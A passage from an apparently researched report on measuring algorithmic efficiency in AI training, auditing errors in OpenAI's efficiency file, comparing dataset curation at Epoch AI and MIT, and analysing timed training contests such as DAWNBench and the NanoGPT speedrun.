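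That count is somewhat low, because Epoch AI's calculation assumes that each of the 16 attention heads in a layer takes in 64 numbers, when each takes in all 1,024. Correcting this raises the total to 9.3 × 10^18, close to the 9.6 × 10^18 that the rule of six gives for 213 million parameters and 7.5 billion tokens. Epoch AI's estimate of the number of parameters makes the same mistake, but it still matches the published 213 million because a second mistake, counting one shared vocabulary table three times, offsets the first. The Transformer's published compute is therefore about 2.4 times too high, mostly because it assumes that the chips ran at nearly full speed.

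### What the confidence labels mean for a comparison

Epoch AI labels its entries by how uncertain they are. "Confident" means the true value should lie within a factor of 3 of the recorded one, "Likely" within a factor of 10, and "Speculative" within a factor of about 31. These are 90% intervals, so the true value should fall outside them for about one entry in ten. An estimate is Confident if its only assumption is a hardware utilization in the usual range. MedBERT, a medical language model, is Likely because its designers didn't say which number format they used, and the format could change the result fourfold. The estimate for GPT-4 is Speculative because it relies on secondhand reports about its hardware and training time.

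An efficiency comparison divides one entry by another, so it carries the errors of both. If the errors are independent and bell-shaped on a logarithmic scale, the factor for one entry has to be raised to the power √2 to give the factor for the ratio. The table applies this to a 44-fold reduction over seven years, the size of OpenAI's result for AlexNet:

| Label on both entries | One entry | Ratio of two entries | True reduction if the data show 44-fold | Doubling time |
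|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confident | within 3× | within about 5× | 9 to 210 | 11 to 26 months |
| Likely | within 10× | within about 26× | 1.7 to 1,100 | 8 months to 9 years |
| Speculative | within 31× | within about 130× | 0.3 to 5,700 | 7 months to no improvement |

Two Confident entries are precise enough to show that efficiency improved over seven years, but not whether it improved faster than Moore's law. Two Likely entries are barely enough to show any improvement, and two Speculative entries are not enough. When the labels differ, most of the error comes from the less certain entry. The ratio of a Confident entry to a Speculative one is accurate to within a factor of about 37.

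The ranges are probably too wide for well-documented models, because the two counting methods agree closely. Each label describes the least certain of three values (compute, parameters and dataset size), so a model with a well-known compute figure can get a low-confidence label because its dataset size is uncertain. The ranges can also be too narrow, because the labels cover uncertainty about missing details but not arithmetic mistakes, which can be of any size.

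### Checking OpenAI's twelve rows

OpenAI's file has no confidence labels, but it is small enough to check every row. Each paper's web link contains a number that gives the year and month its authors posted it on a public archive, except for AlexNet's, which goes to a conference site. The compute figures in the table below are in teraflop/s-days.

| Entry | Listed compute | Recalculated | Listed date | Paper posted |
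|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 3.1 | 3.1 | June 2012 | not available |
| GoogLeNet | 0.71 | 0.71 | September 2014 | September 2014 |
| MobileNet | 0.28 | 0.28 | April 2017 | April 2017 |
| ShuffleNet | 0.15 | 0.15 | July 2017 | July 2017 |
| ShuffleNet v2 | 0.12 | 0.12 | June 2018 | July 2018 |
| EfficientNet-b0 | 0.069 | 0.069 | May 2019 | May 2019 |
| ResNet-50 | 17 | 15 to 16 | January 2015 | December 2015 |
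| EfficientNet-b1 | 0.75 | 2.2 | May 2019 | May 2019 |
| Seq2Seq | 465 | 465 | January 2014 | September 2014 |
| Transformer (base) | 8 | 7.6, or 2.5 at 33% utilization | January 2017 | June 2017 |
| GNMT | 1,620 | 1,620 | January 2016 | September 2016 |
| Transformer (big) | 181 | 181, or 60 at 33% utilization | January 2017 | June 2017 |

The six rows behind the 44-fold result are largely correct. Their compute figures follow from the epochs and operations per image that Hernandez and Brown publish, and the only wrong date is ShuffleNet v2's, which is a month early. Nearly all the problems are in the other six rows.

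OpenAI lists 17 teraflop/s-days for ResNet-50 and 0.75 for EfficientNet-b1, with a reduction factor of 10, but 17 divided by 0.75 is about 23. According to Hernandez and Brown, EfficientNet-b1 needed 71 epochs to reach ResNet-50's accuracy, and Tan and Le report that the model uses 0.70 billion operations per image. With 1.28 million images per epoch, that comes to 0.74 teraflop/s-days, close to the listed 0.75. This total counts only the forward pass, and including the backward pass triples it to 2.2.

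Whoever filled in the row probably left out the factor of three, perhaps by following the formula in Hernandez and Brown's appendix, which also omits it. Training for 90 epochs at about 4 billion operations per image comes to 15 or 16 teraflop/s-days with the factor and only about 5 without it, so the ResNet-50 figure does include it. This explanation is an inference, and it still doesn't reproduce the tenfold reduction stated in the paper, because 17 divided by 2.2 is 7.7. The paper doesn't show the calculation.

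The file lists January dates for ResNet-50, Seq2Seq, GNMT and both versions of the Transformer, and all five dates are wrong. The Transformer paper went online on 12 June 2017, but the file lists 12 January. The other listed days are the 10th and the 26th, which nobody would pick as placeholders, so it seems that someone copied full dates and the months were lost.

Wrongly dating ResNet-50 to January 2015 instead of December 2015 raises the doubling time from 12.5 months to 16, because a tenfold gain by May 2019 then takes 52.6 months instead of 41.6. Hernandez and Brown correctly put ResNet-50 and EfficientNet three and a half years apart when they compare how much compute the two families need to label an image, but they put them four years apart for training.

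These errors affect Hernandez and Brown's finding that efficiency doubled about as fast at ResNet-50's accuracy as at AlexNet's. With the right date, the doubling time at ResNet-50's accuracy is 9 months for a 23-fold gain, 12.5 months for a tenfold gain and 14 months for a 7.7-fold gain. The last figure is best supported by the arithmetic and is close to the 15.4 months calculated for AlexNet's accuracy. The finding therefore still roughly holds, but only because two corrections have opposite effects on the doubling time.

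The dates for Seq2Seq and the Transformer are both several months early, so correcting them alone only shortens the gap from 36 months to 33 and the doubling time from 6.1 months to 5.6. The compute figures have a bigger problem because they are based on different utilization rates. The Seq2Seq figure of 465 teraflop/s-days is five times the 93 in OpenAI's 2018 analysis, since the system combined five networks, and OpenAI's estimate assumes 33% utilization. The Transformer's figure starts from the 3.3 × 10^18 FLOP in its own paper, which is what eight P100s would do in 12 hours at almost full speed.

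If the Transformer's chips also ran at 33%, it reached Seq2Seq's score with about 2.5 teraflop/s-days, and the reduction was about 180-fold instead of 61-fold. The rule of six supports the 33% figure, since it gives 9.8 × 10^17 FLOP for the smaller Transformer's 65 million parameters and 2.5 billion tokens, which is 30% of the published total. With a 180-fold reduction, the doubling time falls to 4.4 months, so progress in translation was probably even faster than Hernandez and Brown, who already considered it fast, had estimated.

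The corrected dates for GNMT and the larger Transformer are 8.5 months apart instead of 11.5, which shortens the doubling time from 3.6 months to 2.7. Their compute figures may treat utilization differently, even though both come from the Transformer paper. The paper rates the K80 chips that trained GNMT at 2.8 trillion operations per second, about a third of the 8.5 trillion peak given in OpenAI's 2018 analysis. If GNMT's figure already allows for 33% utilization and the Transformer's doesn't, the true reduction in compute is about 27-fold instead of 9-fold. But the K80 is a card with two chips, and 2.8 trillion is also roughly the full speed of one chip. If GNMT's designers were counting single chips, the ninefold figure is right.

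These translation figures are hard to check through the file because, in three of the four rows, the link to the supporting analysis is labelled as the Transformer paper but leads to the paper on ShuffleNet v2, an image network. OpenAI had corrected none of these errors by January 2025.

### Errors that cancel in a ratio, and errors that don't

An error that multiplies every entry by the same number cancels when one entry is divided by another. The largest error in Hernandez and Brown's paper is of this kind. AlexNet's value is 266.1 in an appendix column headed "teraflop/s-days", but 3.1 in the main text and in OpenAI's file. AlexNet's training compute works out to 266.1 × 10^15 FLOP, so the column is really in units of 10^15 FLOP and its heading overstates every value 86-fold. The reduction factors are still correct, because 266.1 divided by EfficientNet-b0's 6.0 is 44. But anyone who copied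 266.1 teraflop/s-days into another database would record AlexNet's training compute as 2.3 × 10^19 FLOP, which is as much as the published figure for the larger Transformer five years later.

Multiply-adds raise the same issue less visibly. Chips can usually do a multiplication and the addition after it in a single instruction. Epoch AI counts this as 2 FLOP, as chip makers do when they state peak speeds. Recent papers on other subjects often do the same, including *OCCAM* (2026), on models of single cells. Image researchers usually count it as 1 FLOP. *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (2015), which introduced ResNet, defines its FLOP as multiply-adds and gives 3.6 billion for the 34-layer network.

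All eight image rows in OpenAI's file follow the image researchers. Hernandez and Brown use 3.43 billion operations for the 34-layer ResNet, close to the count of multiply-adds in the ResNet paper. Tan and Le's table has 4.1 billion for ResNet-50, and *ResRep* (2020), which explicitly counts multiply-adds, has 4.09 billion, so the EfficientNet figures in the same table must be multiply-adds too. For AlexNet, OpenAI's own 2018 analysis doubles the count and reports 5.4 teraflop/s-days where the file has 3.1. (Doubling 3.1 gives 6.2, and the rest of the difference comes from slightly different inputs and rounding.)

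Counting a multiply-add as two operations, as Epoch AI does, would double the figures for both AlexNet and EfficientNet-b0, so the 44-fold reduction would stay the same. Comparisons with other data would change. Training EfficientNet-b0 to the threshold would come to about 1.2 × 10^16 FLOP, which makes Grok 4's training run about 40 billion times as large, rather than 80 billion. The translation figures in OpenAI's file are mostly based on chip speeds, which already count a multiply-add as two operations, so they are in different units from the image figures in the same file.

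An error in only one of the two entries being compared doesn't cancel out, and neither do errors in dates. The missing factor of three for EfficientNet-b1 and the near-full utilization assumed for the Transformer both change the reduction factor proportionally. A threefold error equals 1.6 doublings. For a 44-fold gain (5.5 doublings), that would shorten the doubling time by roughly a quarter or lengthen it by roughly two fifths, depending on the error's direction. For a ninefold gain (3.2 doublings), it could cut the doubling time by a third or double it. Date errors also matter more over short periods. An 11-month error, like the one in ResNet-50's date, would change AlexNet's doubling time by only 13%, because that is measured over seven years.

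Some errors seem to affect every entry equally but change over time, which can create a false trend. Suppose an analyst assumes 33% chip utilization for every large language model. Epoch AI cites utilization of about 25% for GPT-3, which OpenAI trained in 2020, and 56.5% for Google's later LaMDA. The assumption would overstate GPT-3's compute by a third and understate LaMDA's by about 40%. If the two models had reached the same score with the same number of operations, the data would show a 2.3-fold gain in algorithmic efficiency, even though only chip utilization had improved.

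## How contributors submit entries and who checks them

Since 2020, anyone with a GitHub account has been able to propose corrections to the errors in OpenAI's file. Outsiders are also invited to contribute to the other public datasets, but these differ in how much work contributing takes and whether anyone is paid to respond.

### Pull requests to OpenAI

When OpenAI announced the file in May 2020, it said that there were probably efficiency records it didn't know about and asked researchers to submit them. A contributor had to make three changes in a single pull request:

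1. Add the entry to the data file.
2. Add the same entry to the tables on the repository's front page.
3. Put the supporting calculation in a folder named "analysis".

OpenAI pointed to its 2018 analysis and the appendices of Hernandez and Brown's paper for examples of such calculations. A contributor who followed the paper's printed formula, which omits a factor of three, would have reported a third of the true compute, enough to set a false record.

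The rules on training data differed by task. Image networks could train only on ImageNet pictures, without captions written by people, though contributors could use software to make altered copies of the pictures. Translation systems could train on any data. OpenAI said it might later split the translation results into categories, but until it did, an entry could set a record through better training data alone, and the table wouldn't show that.

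OpenAI promised to credit the original authors and their collaborators, and invited suggestions for further benchmarks by email. It didn't name a reviewer or say how it would check submissions. It also asked contributors to keep two copies of the same table consistent, though its own staff hadn't done so. For five of the twelve entries, the front page links to the supporting analysis, but the link is blank in the data file.

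VentureBeat (2020) reported the launch, along with the data rules and the promise of credit. Even so, the repository, which OpenAI had created on 13 April 2020, last changed on 1 June, less than a month after the announcement. A later copy holds only the original twelve entries, and the analysis folder contains only a placeholder.

No outside entry made it into the file, though someone may have sent one. In January 2025 the repository had no open issues or pull requests, which GitHub counts together, so no submission was waiting for an answer. That count leaves out pull requests that OpenAI had declined or contributors had withdrawn. Users had also made 27 forks, or personal copies, of the repository. Making a fork is usually the first step towards a pull request, but many people do it only to keep a copy.

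### MIT's Computer Progress

Thompson and colleagues launched the website Computer Progress in late 2021 to publish the data behind *The Computational Limits of Deep Learning*. According to InfoQ's *MIT Researchers Investigate Deep Learning's Computational Burden* (2021), the site linked each result to its source paper and called on researchers to submit their own results. Computer Progress' *The Computation Limits of Deep Learning* only invites visitors to open the database and "point out any errors or suggest changes". The page gives no standard of evidence and doesn't identify who decides which changes to accept.

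Thompson and colleagues did the original checking themselves. They searched a public archive for papers on each benchmark, read them by hand and recorded the score, the network's size, the operations per pass, the chips and the training time. They then compared their data with the benchmark's website, where authors upload papers and code along with their scores. That comparison can catch a miscopied score but does little to check compute, which few authors reported anywhere. They took chip speeds mostly from manufacturers or public sources such as Wikipedia.

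Each paper's date came automatically from its number in the archive. OpenAI could have avoided all five of its wrong January dates this way.

The data seem to stop in mid-2022. The best image classifier in the revised paper is CoCa, which its designers posted in May 2022. The paper's best English–German translation system, Transformer Cycle (Rev), is also the first of ten models on the site's translation list. Computer Progress dates all three of its projects to 2022. Someone may have corrected individual rows since then without changing any of these details.

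Before it stopped, the dataset had grown from 1,058 papers to 1,527, and the conclusions had changed. The compute for object detection (finding and naming the objects in a picture) rose with about the 50th power of performance in the version that InfoQ described, and with the 16th power in the revision. Halving the error would take about 10^15 times as much compute on the old estimate and about 65,000 times as much on the new one. Thompson and colleagues added papers and reworked their analysis between the two versions, so it isn't clear how much of the change came from the new data.

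### From a volunteer spreadsheet to Epoch AI's database

Epoch AI's database also began as a spreadsheet that anyone could add to. Jaime Sevilla and Pablo Villalobos had collected data on just over 100 AI systems when Sevilla used the post *Parameter count of ML systems through time* to ask readers for more. Each entry needed a reference, a subject area, the system's main task, a date and a parameter count, with an explanation that made the count easy to double-check. Readers could submit entries by email, private message, a reply to the post or a comment in the spreadsheet.

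Sevilla also looked for volunteers for an hour a week. Anyone who could work out an image network's parameter count from its design qualified. Epoch AI's *Parameter Counts in Machine Learning* describes the first published version, which covered 139 systems. In July 2021, Sevilla (2021) asked for more people to attend weekly meetings, read assigned papers and fill in the spreadsheet.

At that stage the project recorded parameters rather than compute, because papers usually state the number of parameters or make it easy to calculate. By 2022 the project's title included compute. Epoch AI's *Parameter, Compute and Data Trends in Machine Learning* (2022) was a public spreadsheet where readers could comment on errors and suggest papers through a linked form. Epoch AI retired the spreadsheet in January 2024 and directed readers to a database on its website.

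Epoch AI's *Epoch Database Guide*, from the time of that move, describes a much fuller checking procedure than OpenAI or MIT published. Outside volunteers submitted models through a public form, and each submission was labeled "Unverified" until the database manager reviewed and added it. Contributors had to supply only the model's name and publication date, and the reviewer could fill in even those. Contributors who gave a compute figure were supposed to include the calculation and the source of each number, with the page number.

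Reviewers compared each model's size with that of similar models, and its compute with that of others from the same year. They checked figures labelled "Confident" more closely than the rest. Epoch AI didn't expect them to redo all the work, but it advised them to examine a new contributor's entries thoroughly. The manager arranged occasional spot checks of entries already in the database. If someone found an error that nobody could fix, staff marked the entry "Wrong", which removed it from the main list.

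Comparing an entry with models from the same year would probably reveal a mistake like the 86-fold unit error in Hernandez and Brown's appendix. It would rarely reveal a missing factor of three, because models from the same year often differ by much more than that. To find the smaller error, someone has to repeat the calculation, which any reader can do using the notes. By November 2026, 1,690 of the 3,731 models had such notes, according to Epoch AI.

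According to the guide, people who identified missing systems could be paid. In its current documentation, Epoch AI mentions neither the payment nor the form and asks readers to email suggestions and corrections instead. Staff now find new models themselves by running an automated web search each week and following news, company releases and benchmarks. They aim to add major models within two weeks and the most prominent within days, but less prominent ones can take months.

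The database held 3,545 models on 13 June 2026 and grew by 186 over roughly the next five months, or about eight a week.

Epoch AI's descriptions of the database have sometimes been out of date. The citation threshold for a notable model is 1,000 on its main page but 5,000 in the detailed rules. One page defines frontier models as the ten with the most training compute at release, and another uses the top five. In June 2024, Epoch AI redefined its confidence labels to describe how large an estimate's error might be instead of how many assumptions it needed. The changelog records the new definition but no review of older labels, so some entries may still have labels that staff chose under the old one.

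### Which models Epoch AI includes

Epoch AI includes a model if reliable documentation shows that it exists, if it learns from data, and if someone actually trained it. That rules out a purely theoretical design. Staff then mark a model as notable if it meets at least one of these criteria:

- more than 5,000 citations
- a training cost above $1 million in 2023 dollars, or at least 1% of the cost of the most expensive model so far, whichever is higher
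- more than a million monthly users
- the best performance at the time on a recognized benchmark
- comparable historical importance

A benchmark counts as recognized if it has at least 100 citations, if at least three research groups have made ten or more submissions to it, or if it was a key result in a reputable peer-reviewed publication. Staff can also mark a model as notable at their discretion.

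These criteria make sense for tracking the largest and most influential systems, but they hinder the study of efficiency. Matching AlexNet with less compute than ever before would not by itself meet any of the five. Such a network would be cheap to train, and its score would be more than a decade behind the best. Epoch AI also prefers the version that used the most compute when a model family comes in several sizes. For EfficientNet, that would favour B7, the largest network, over B0, which holds the efficiency record in OpenAI's file.

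Epoch AI has two partial remedies. Staff may use their discretion for a model with an unusually good trade-off between cost and performance, and the full database includes models that are not notable, including some that staff found while researching algorithmic progress. Only 1,128 of the 3,731 models met a notability criterion in November 2026, so an analyst who downloads only the notable models leaves out more than two thirds of the database, probably including many of the cheaper systems.

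The database's coverage also varies by field and period. In June 2026 it had 1,801 language models from 2018 onwards but only 536 vision models. For 2010 to 2018, when most of OpenAI's image records appeared, it had 152 vision models. Epoch AI describes its coverage of those years as fair but less thorough.

### The loss of Papers with Code

Leaderboards are one way to find models for such a database. For years the largest public collection of leaderboards was Papers with Code, where researchers looked up the best results on a benchmark and the code behind them. Owen and Rahman, who wrote Epoch AI's documentation, list the site among their sources. Thompson and colleagues don't name the benchmark website they used for cross-checking, but their description fits Papers with Code.

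Facebook, now Meta, bought the site in December 2019 and promised to keep it neutral, open and free. It stopped working without notice on 24 or 25 July 2025, according to *Papers with Code* (2026) by Codesota, a rival leaderboard site. The address soon led to a list of popular papers at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, and the 9,327 leaderboards were gone. A commenter on Hacker News (2026) who said he had managed the site at Meta accused the company of letting it "rot".

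Copies of the data survive, but nobody adds to them. Coursera reports that the site's own data repository last changed on 8 September 2025. The repository contains no results newer than the final snapshot, so anyone who wants to match a 2026 model's score with its compute in Epoch AI's table has to get the score from another source.

Niels (2026), in *Relaunching PapersWithCode with new features*, describes a successor to PapersWithCode that appeared in May 2026 at a similar address. He built it as a member of Hugging Face's open-source team. Authors submit a paper, and AI fills in the task, the code and the results. The site had about 3,000 results after a week, and Niels wrote on Hacker News that he was checking the results himself for the time being.

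The new leaderboards can show several measures for one benchmark. Niels gives the examples of accuracy and running speed, such as the number of video frames an object detector handles per second. Training compute is not among them, though the site could presumably add it. Hugging Face also has its own leaderboards, which rank models by score, according to its *Accessing Benchmark Leaderboard Data*.

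HyperAI's *Image Classification On Imagenet* leaderboard has columns for hardware burden and operations per network pass. Of the first six models listed, only Xception has an entry in either column. Its hardware burden is given as "87G". If that meant 87 billion FLOP, it would be enough to label about 100 photographs at the listed 0.838 billion operations each, but far too little to train the network. The intended unit is probably the gigaflop, which Thompson and colleagues used in an early chart of hardware burden. The total would then be a billion times larger, at 8.7 × 10^19 FLOP, which is plausible for a large image network.

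### Open entry against staff curation

| | OpenAI's file | Computer Progress | Epoch AI's models table |
|---|---|---|---|
| What an outsider does | Edits two tables and adds a calculation | Opens the database and suggests changes | Sends an email |
| Credit offered | To original authors and collaborators | None stated for visitors | A list of 32 staff and collaborators |
| Checking | No procedure published | Manual review by the research team | Staff review, notes and confidence labels |
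| Size | 12 entries | 785 models in the 2022 paper | 3,731 models |
| Latest sign of upkeep | June 2020 | 2022 | November 2026 |

The strongest argument for open entry is that a network's developers already have its learning curve and know how well their chips performed. OpenAI designed its procedure to collect this information.

Developers had little to gain from submitting an entry, which would appear as one line in a file that few people read. In 2020, few researchers would have benefited much from showing that they could match a 2012 network with little compute. They would also have had to find the right point on the learning curve, write up the calculation and edit two tables.

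GitHub probably wasn't the obstacle. OpenAI later ran a contest there to train the best small language model within ten minutes on eight H100 chips. According to OpenAI's *What Parameter Golf taught us*, the contest drew more than 2,000 submissions from over 1,000 people in eight weeks. OpenAI gave entrants a starting model, the data and the scoring scripts, so they could see at once whether they had improved on the baseline. Checking entries was also simpler because the organizers could run the submitted code, whereas someone reviewing a compute figure for an old training run can only examine the calculation.

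Datasets curated by staff have been larger and better maintained, and they apply one set of definitions across thousands of models. However, staff choose what to include based on their own priorities. Epoch AI was set up to study trends in AI as a whole, so its database favours notable models and records total compute. Staff can also repeat a mistake across many entries if their instructions are wrong. The faulty formula for convolutional layers in Epoch AI's documentation could have caused this.

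Neither approach protects a dataset from losing its owner's support. Papers with Code was open to contributors and far larger than OpenAI's file, yet it ended when Meta stopped running it. Epoch AI reduces this risk by letting anyone reuse its data with credit and by updating the downloadable file daily (*Data on AI Models*, 2025). If Epoch AI closed, others could continue from a recent copy, but they would still have to pay people to maintain it.

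Epoch AI's earlier arrangement, with a public form and a manager who reviewed every submission, seems the best fit for this kind of data because developers could supply what only they know and someone would be responsible for checking it. To help measure efficiency, the form would also need fields for the benchmark, the score and the compute used to reach that score. The 2024 guide lists none of these for the main table.

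## Timed training records on fixed hardware

The organizers of a timed contest set a target score, and contributors try to reach it faster or more cheaply than anyone before them, without having to estimate FLOP. Each accepted run becomes a dated entry, usually with its code and logs, so anyone who doubts the result can run the code again.

### DAWNBench and MLPerf

Researchers at Stanford University launched DAWNBench in 2017 because many ways of speeding up training also change what a network learns. Rounding numbers more coarsely, for example, makes each step faster but can make the finished network less accurate on new data, as Coleman, Kang and colleagues explain in *Analysis of DAWNBench, a Time-to-Accuracy Machine Learning Performance Benchmark*. Timing training until the network reaches a fixed accuracy captures both effects. Entrants in DAWNBench's ImageNet contest could use any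 hardware, and the organizers ranked them separately by time and by the cost of renting the machines.

Hernandez and Brown date the $12.60 entry to September 2017, which can't be right, because the earliest entries in DAWNBench's tables are from October 2017. The final tables on Stanford DAWN's *DAWNBench* page date it to September 2018. The starting cost of $2,323 is also doubtful. Petrik (2018), in *DAWNBench v1 Deep Learning Benchmark Results*, puts the organizers' best initial entry at $1,112.64. By that figure, the cost fell by a factor of 88 instead of 184. The higher figure may come from a more expensive initial entry.

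| Date | Cost | Network | Hardware and software |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | $1,112.64 | Initial entry | 8 Nvidia K80s |
| January 2018 | $358.22 | ResNet-50 | 8 Nvidia V100s |
| March 2018 | $82.07 | ResNet-50 | Google TPU v2, TensorFlow 1.7 |
| April 2018 | $58.53 | ResNet-50 | Google TPU v2, TensorFlow 1.8 |
| April 2018 | $49.30 | AmoebaNet-D | Google TPU, TensorFlow 1.8 |
| September 2018 | $12.60 | ResNet-50 | Google TPU, TensorFlow 1.11 |
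| March 2020 | $7.43 | ResNet-50 | One Alibaba Cloud machine |

From January 2018 to March 2020, the cost of training a ResNet-50 fell 48-fold. Fewer passes through the data would account for the whole saving only if entrants had cut the usual 90 epochs to fewer than two. Some entrants also reduced computation by starting with small images, but most of the fall must have come from chips, prices and software. Updating TensorFlow from 1.7 to 1.8 alone made training 1.4 times faster on the same hardware.

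DAWNBench's official table lists the price of a run by fast.ai, a research and teaching group, as $72.40. The group said in *Training Imagenet in 3 hours for USD 25* (2018) that DAWNBench hadn't used its actual cost.

Training times fell from ten and a half days to 2 minutes 38 seconds, much further than costs, because entrants could add machines. A team at Alibaba set the final time record with 16 machines. Its 16-machine entry in the cost table cost $14.42, about twice as much as its run on one machine.

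DAWNBench stopped taking entries on 27 March 2020 in favour of MLPerf, an industry benchmark that DAWNBench's organizers had helped to create. MLPerf Training sets a target score for each of several tasks. Entrants in its closed division must train a prescribed model, so closed results are of little use for measuring algorithmic efficiency. The open division lets entrants change the model and the method, but most submitters are chip makers, server makers and cloud companies, which mostly enter the closed division to show off their hardware.

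MLPerf times are also easy to misread as full training times. In the Llama 3.1 405B benchmark, entrants start from weights that Meta had already trained and time a short stretch of further training. In *Azure achieves record MLPerf training time for Llama 405B using 8,192-GPU cluster*, azinheidarshenas reports that Microsoft's cloud service completed this benchmark in just over seven minutes in version 6.0. Meta trained the model on about 15 trillion tokens, or 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP by the rule of six. To do that in seven minutes, each of the 8,192 chips would have to run hundreds of times faster than any existing chip.

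### The NanoGPT speedrun

NanoGPT entrants race to reach a cross-entropy loss of 3.28 or less on about 10.5 million tokens from FineWeb, a collection of web text, using eight H100s. Cross-entropy measures how badly a model predicts the next token, and a loss of 3.28 means the model gives the correct token a typical probability of about 1 in 27. The target comes from a run by Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, who retrained the smallest version of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model. His run took 45 minutes and is the first entry in the table.

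Jordan sets only three rules: entrants may not change the stream of training or test tokens, may not use extra compiler settings, and must supply enough runs to show at p < 0.01 that their average loss is no higher than 3.28. A method whose true average was above the target would therefore pass less than 1% of the time. With eight runs, a standard t-test requires the average to be below 3.28 by slightly more than the standard deviation of single runs. *modded nanoGPT WR* (djdumpling, 2026) puts the random variation in eight-run tests at about 0.0014.

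The rules exclude some real improvements. In January 2025, when the record was 2.99 minutes, a contributor reached the target in 2.77 minutes by splitting the text into tokens differently. Jordan lists the run as notable but not as a record because it changed the token stream.

Five records gained more than the rest:

| Record | Date | Main change | Minutes before | Minutes after | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
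| 2 | June 2024 | Better learning rate and a newer way to encode word positions | 45 | 31.4 | 1.43 |
| 3 | October 2024 | Muon, a new optimizer | 31.4 | 24.9 | 1.26 |
| 5 | October 2024 | Several updates to the network's design | 22.3 | 15.2 | 1.47 |
| 9 | November 2024 | Extra shortcuts between layers, among other changes | 10.8 | 8.2 | 1.32 |
| 12 | November 2024 | FlexAttention, a tool for limiting which tokens the model compares | 7.2 | 5.03 | 1.43 |

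Together these five made training five times faster. Most of the other gains were small, and METR (2026) finds that no record after the 19th cut the time by more than 8%. By June 2026 the lowest announced time was 77.34 seconds, 35 times faster than Karpathy's run.

Over the two years, the time halved about every five months on average, but it halved every two months up to January 2025 and only about every 13 months after that. The early pace was fast mostly because Karpathy's version lacked many techniques that other researchers had already published, and the early entrants added them. METR attributes a 6.7-fold speedup to ideas imported directly from elsewhere, 3.0-fold to adapted ideas and only 1.6-fold to ideas invented in the contest.

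The later gains also took much more work. METR estimates that a 1% speedup cost about $200 of labour before the 19th record and $2,500 afterwards, based on two interviews and an AI model's reading of the code. The whole contest took about 1,650 hours. These figures are rough and leave out the earlier research that contributors drew on.

### Official times

The official times exclude some of the work, and the rules for what counts have changed. After the 21st record, Jordan banned a compiler setting that saved about three seconds of training but required 25 minutes of untimed preparation, and started timing ten steps that had previously been untimed. These changes raised the time for the same method from 2.933 to 2.997 minutes. The official times still exclude compilation, which takes about five minutes on the first run.

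Contributors' machines also differ slightly in speed, so each contributor reruns the old record alongside the new version and reports the difference. In one case that METR describes, the official record was 86.10 seconds, but the contributor's rerun took 86.74. The new version took 86.22 seconds, which was slower than the official record but 0.52 seconds faster than the rerun. The maintainer verified this gain and subtracted it from the official time, giving a new record of 85.58 seconds. This is a sensible way to compare two methods, but an error in any measured difference carries over into every later record.

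### nanochat's time to GPT-2

Karpathy runs a similar leaderboard in nanochat, his project for training small chatbots. According to its *Leaderboard* page, entrants must use eight H100s to train a model that beats the largest GPT-2, which has 1.6 billion parameters, on CORE, a combination of 22 tests of knowledge and reasoning. The score to beat is 0.256525.

In 2019, OpenAI trained GPT-2 in 168 hours on 32 Google TPU v3 chips, which cost about $43,000. Karpathy's first leaderboard entry, from 29 January 2026, took 3.04 hours and cost about $73. A larger model with lower-precision arithmetic took 2.91 hours on 2 February, and bigger batches cut the time to 2.76 hours on 5 February. RepoPilot, a site that summarizes code projects, reports that the time had fallen to 1.65 hours by 14 March, or about $40 at the same hourly price. The changes in between included a switch to ClimbMix, an Nvidia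 training dataset.

NanoGPT's rules would have forbidden that switch, so nanochat's times also reflect progress in data. But nanochat's acceptance criteria are stricter about generality, requiring a change to work across models of different sizes. They also exclude code that is too "esoteric or hacky". They include no significance test, although the instructions warn that CORE can be noisy and ask entrants to report the model's loss as well. The first three entries beat the required score by only 0.001 to 0.004.

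### From minutes to FLOP

A time on known chips converts to FLOP through the hardware-burden formula and an allowance for utilization. An H100 can do about 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so the most that Karpathy's 45-minute NanoGPT run could have used is:

8 chips × 45 × 60 seconds × 989 × 10^12 FLOP/s = 2.1 × 10^19 FLOP

Jordan also gives the number of training tokens for this run and for the three-minute version of early 2025, so the rule of six provides a second estimate:

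| | Karpathy's run | Early 2025 | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 45 minutes | 3 minutes | 15 |
| FLOP at peak speed | 2.1 × 10^19 | 1.4 × 10^18 | 15 |
| Training tokens | 10 billion | 0.73 billion | 13.7 |
| FLOP by the rule of six | 7.4 × 10^18 | 5.4 × 10^17 | 13.7 |
| Implied utilization | 35% | 38% | |

On this estimate, fewer operations account for a factor of 13.7, and faster execution accounts for the remaining 1.1. Gundlach, in *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress*, had AI models estimate the FLOP of each record holder and also found a factor of about 1.1 from faster execution over the contest's whole history. The rule of six is only approximate here, because contributors changed parameter counts and the attention pattern.

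The 1.1 is also a net figure. Three of the early records came from spreading the optimizer's work across the chips, updating PyTorch and storing intermediate results in 16-bit form. Together these made training 1.33 times faster without changing the rule-of-six count. Since 1.33 is more than 1.1, either other changes slowed execution or the count leaves out some of the work. Engineering mattered more later on. By the rough estimates in *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months*, engineering changes such as faster attention code and loading data in the background accounted for 9 of 28 seconds saved in 2025.

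Assuming the wrong utilization can easily cause a larger error than this. nanochat reports 4.33 × 10^19 FLOP for a run of 10,949 seconds on eight H100s, which is a utilization of 50%. Using the 35% from Karpathy's NanoGPT run instead would underestimate the compute by 30%.

Other comparisons depend much more on hardware and software. In nanochat's *Beating GPT-2 for &lt;&lt;$100*, Karpathy credits better chips, software, algorithms and data together for the fall in GPT-2's training cost from $43,000 to $73. Gundlach tries to separate these factors for an earlier 2024 run that cost $672. He attributes about a 10-fold reduction to cheaper hardware and a 3-fold reduction to fewer operations, leaving roughly 2.25-fold for better use of the chips.

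Gundlach's hardware factor is probably too high because it uses a peak speed for the H100 of 1,979 trillion operations per second. Nvidia quotes that speed for a mode that skips zeros, which ordinary training doesn't use. Using the peak without that mode, 989 trillion, hardware accounts for a factor of about 5.5, and the remainder rises to between four and five. Gundlach also warns that the prices and the estimate of GPT-2's training could be off by a factor of four.

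In contests on other kinds of model, the speedup can come from a different mix of sources. In *Speedrunning Tabular Foundation Model Pretraining*, contributors use a single chip to train a model that makes predictions from tables of data. They cut the training time from 74.32 minutes to 0.92, a factor of 81, and the number of training datasets by a factor of 22. The remaining factor of 3.7 came from doing less work per dataset or doing it faster, but the times alone don't show how much each contributed.

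### Records set by AI agents

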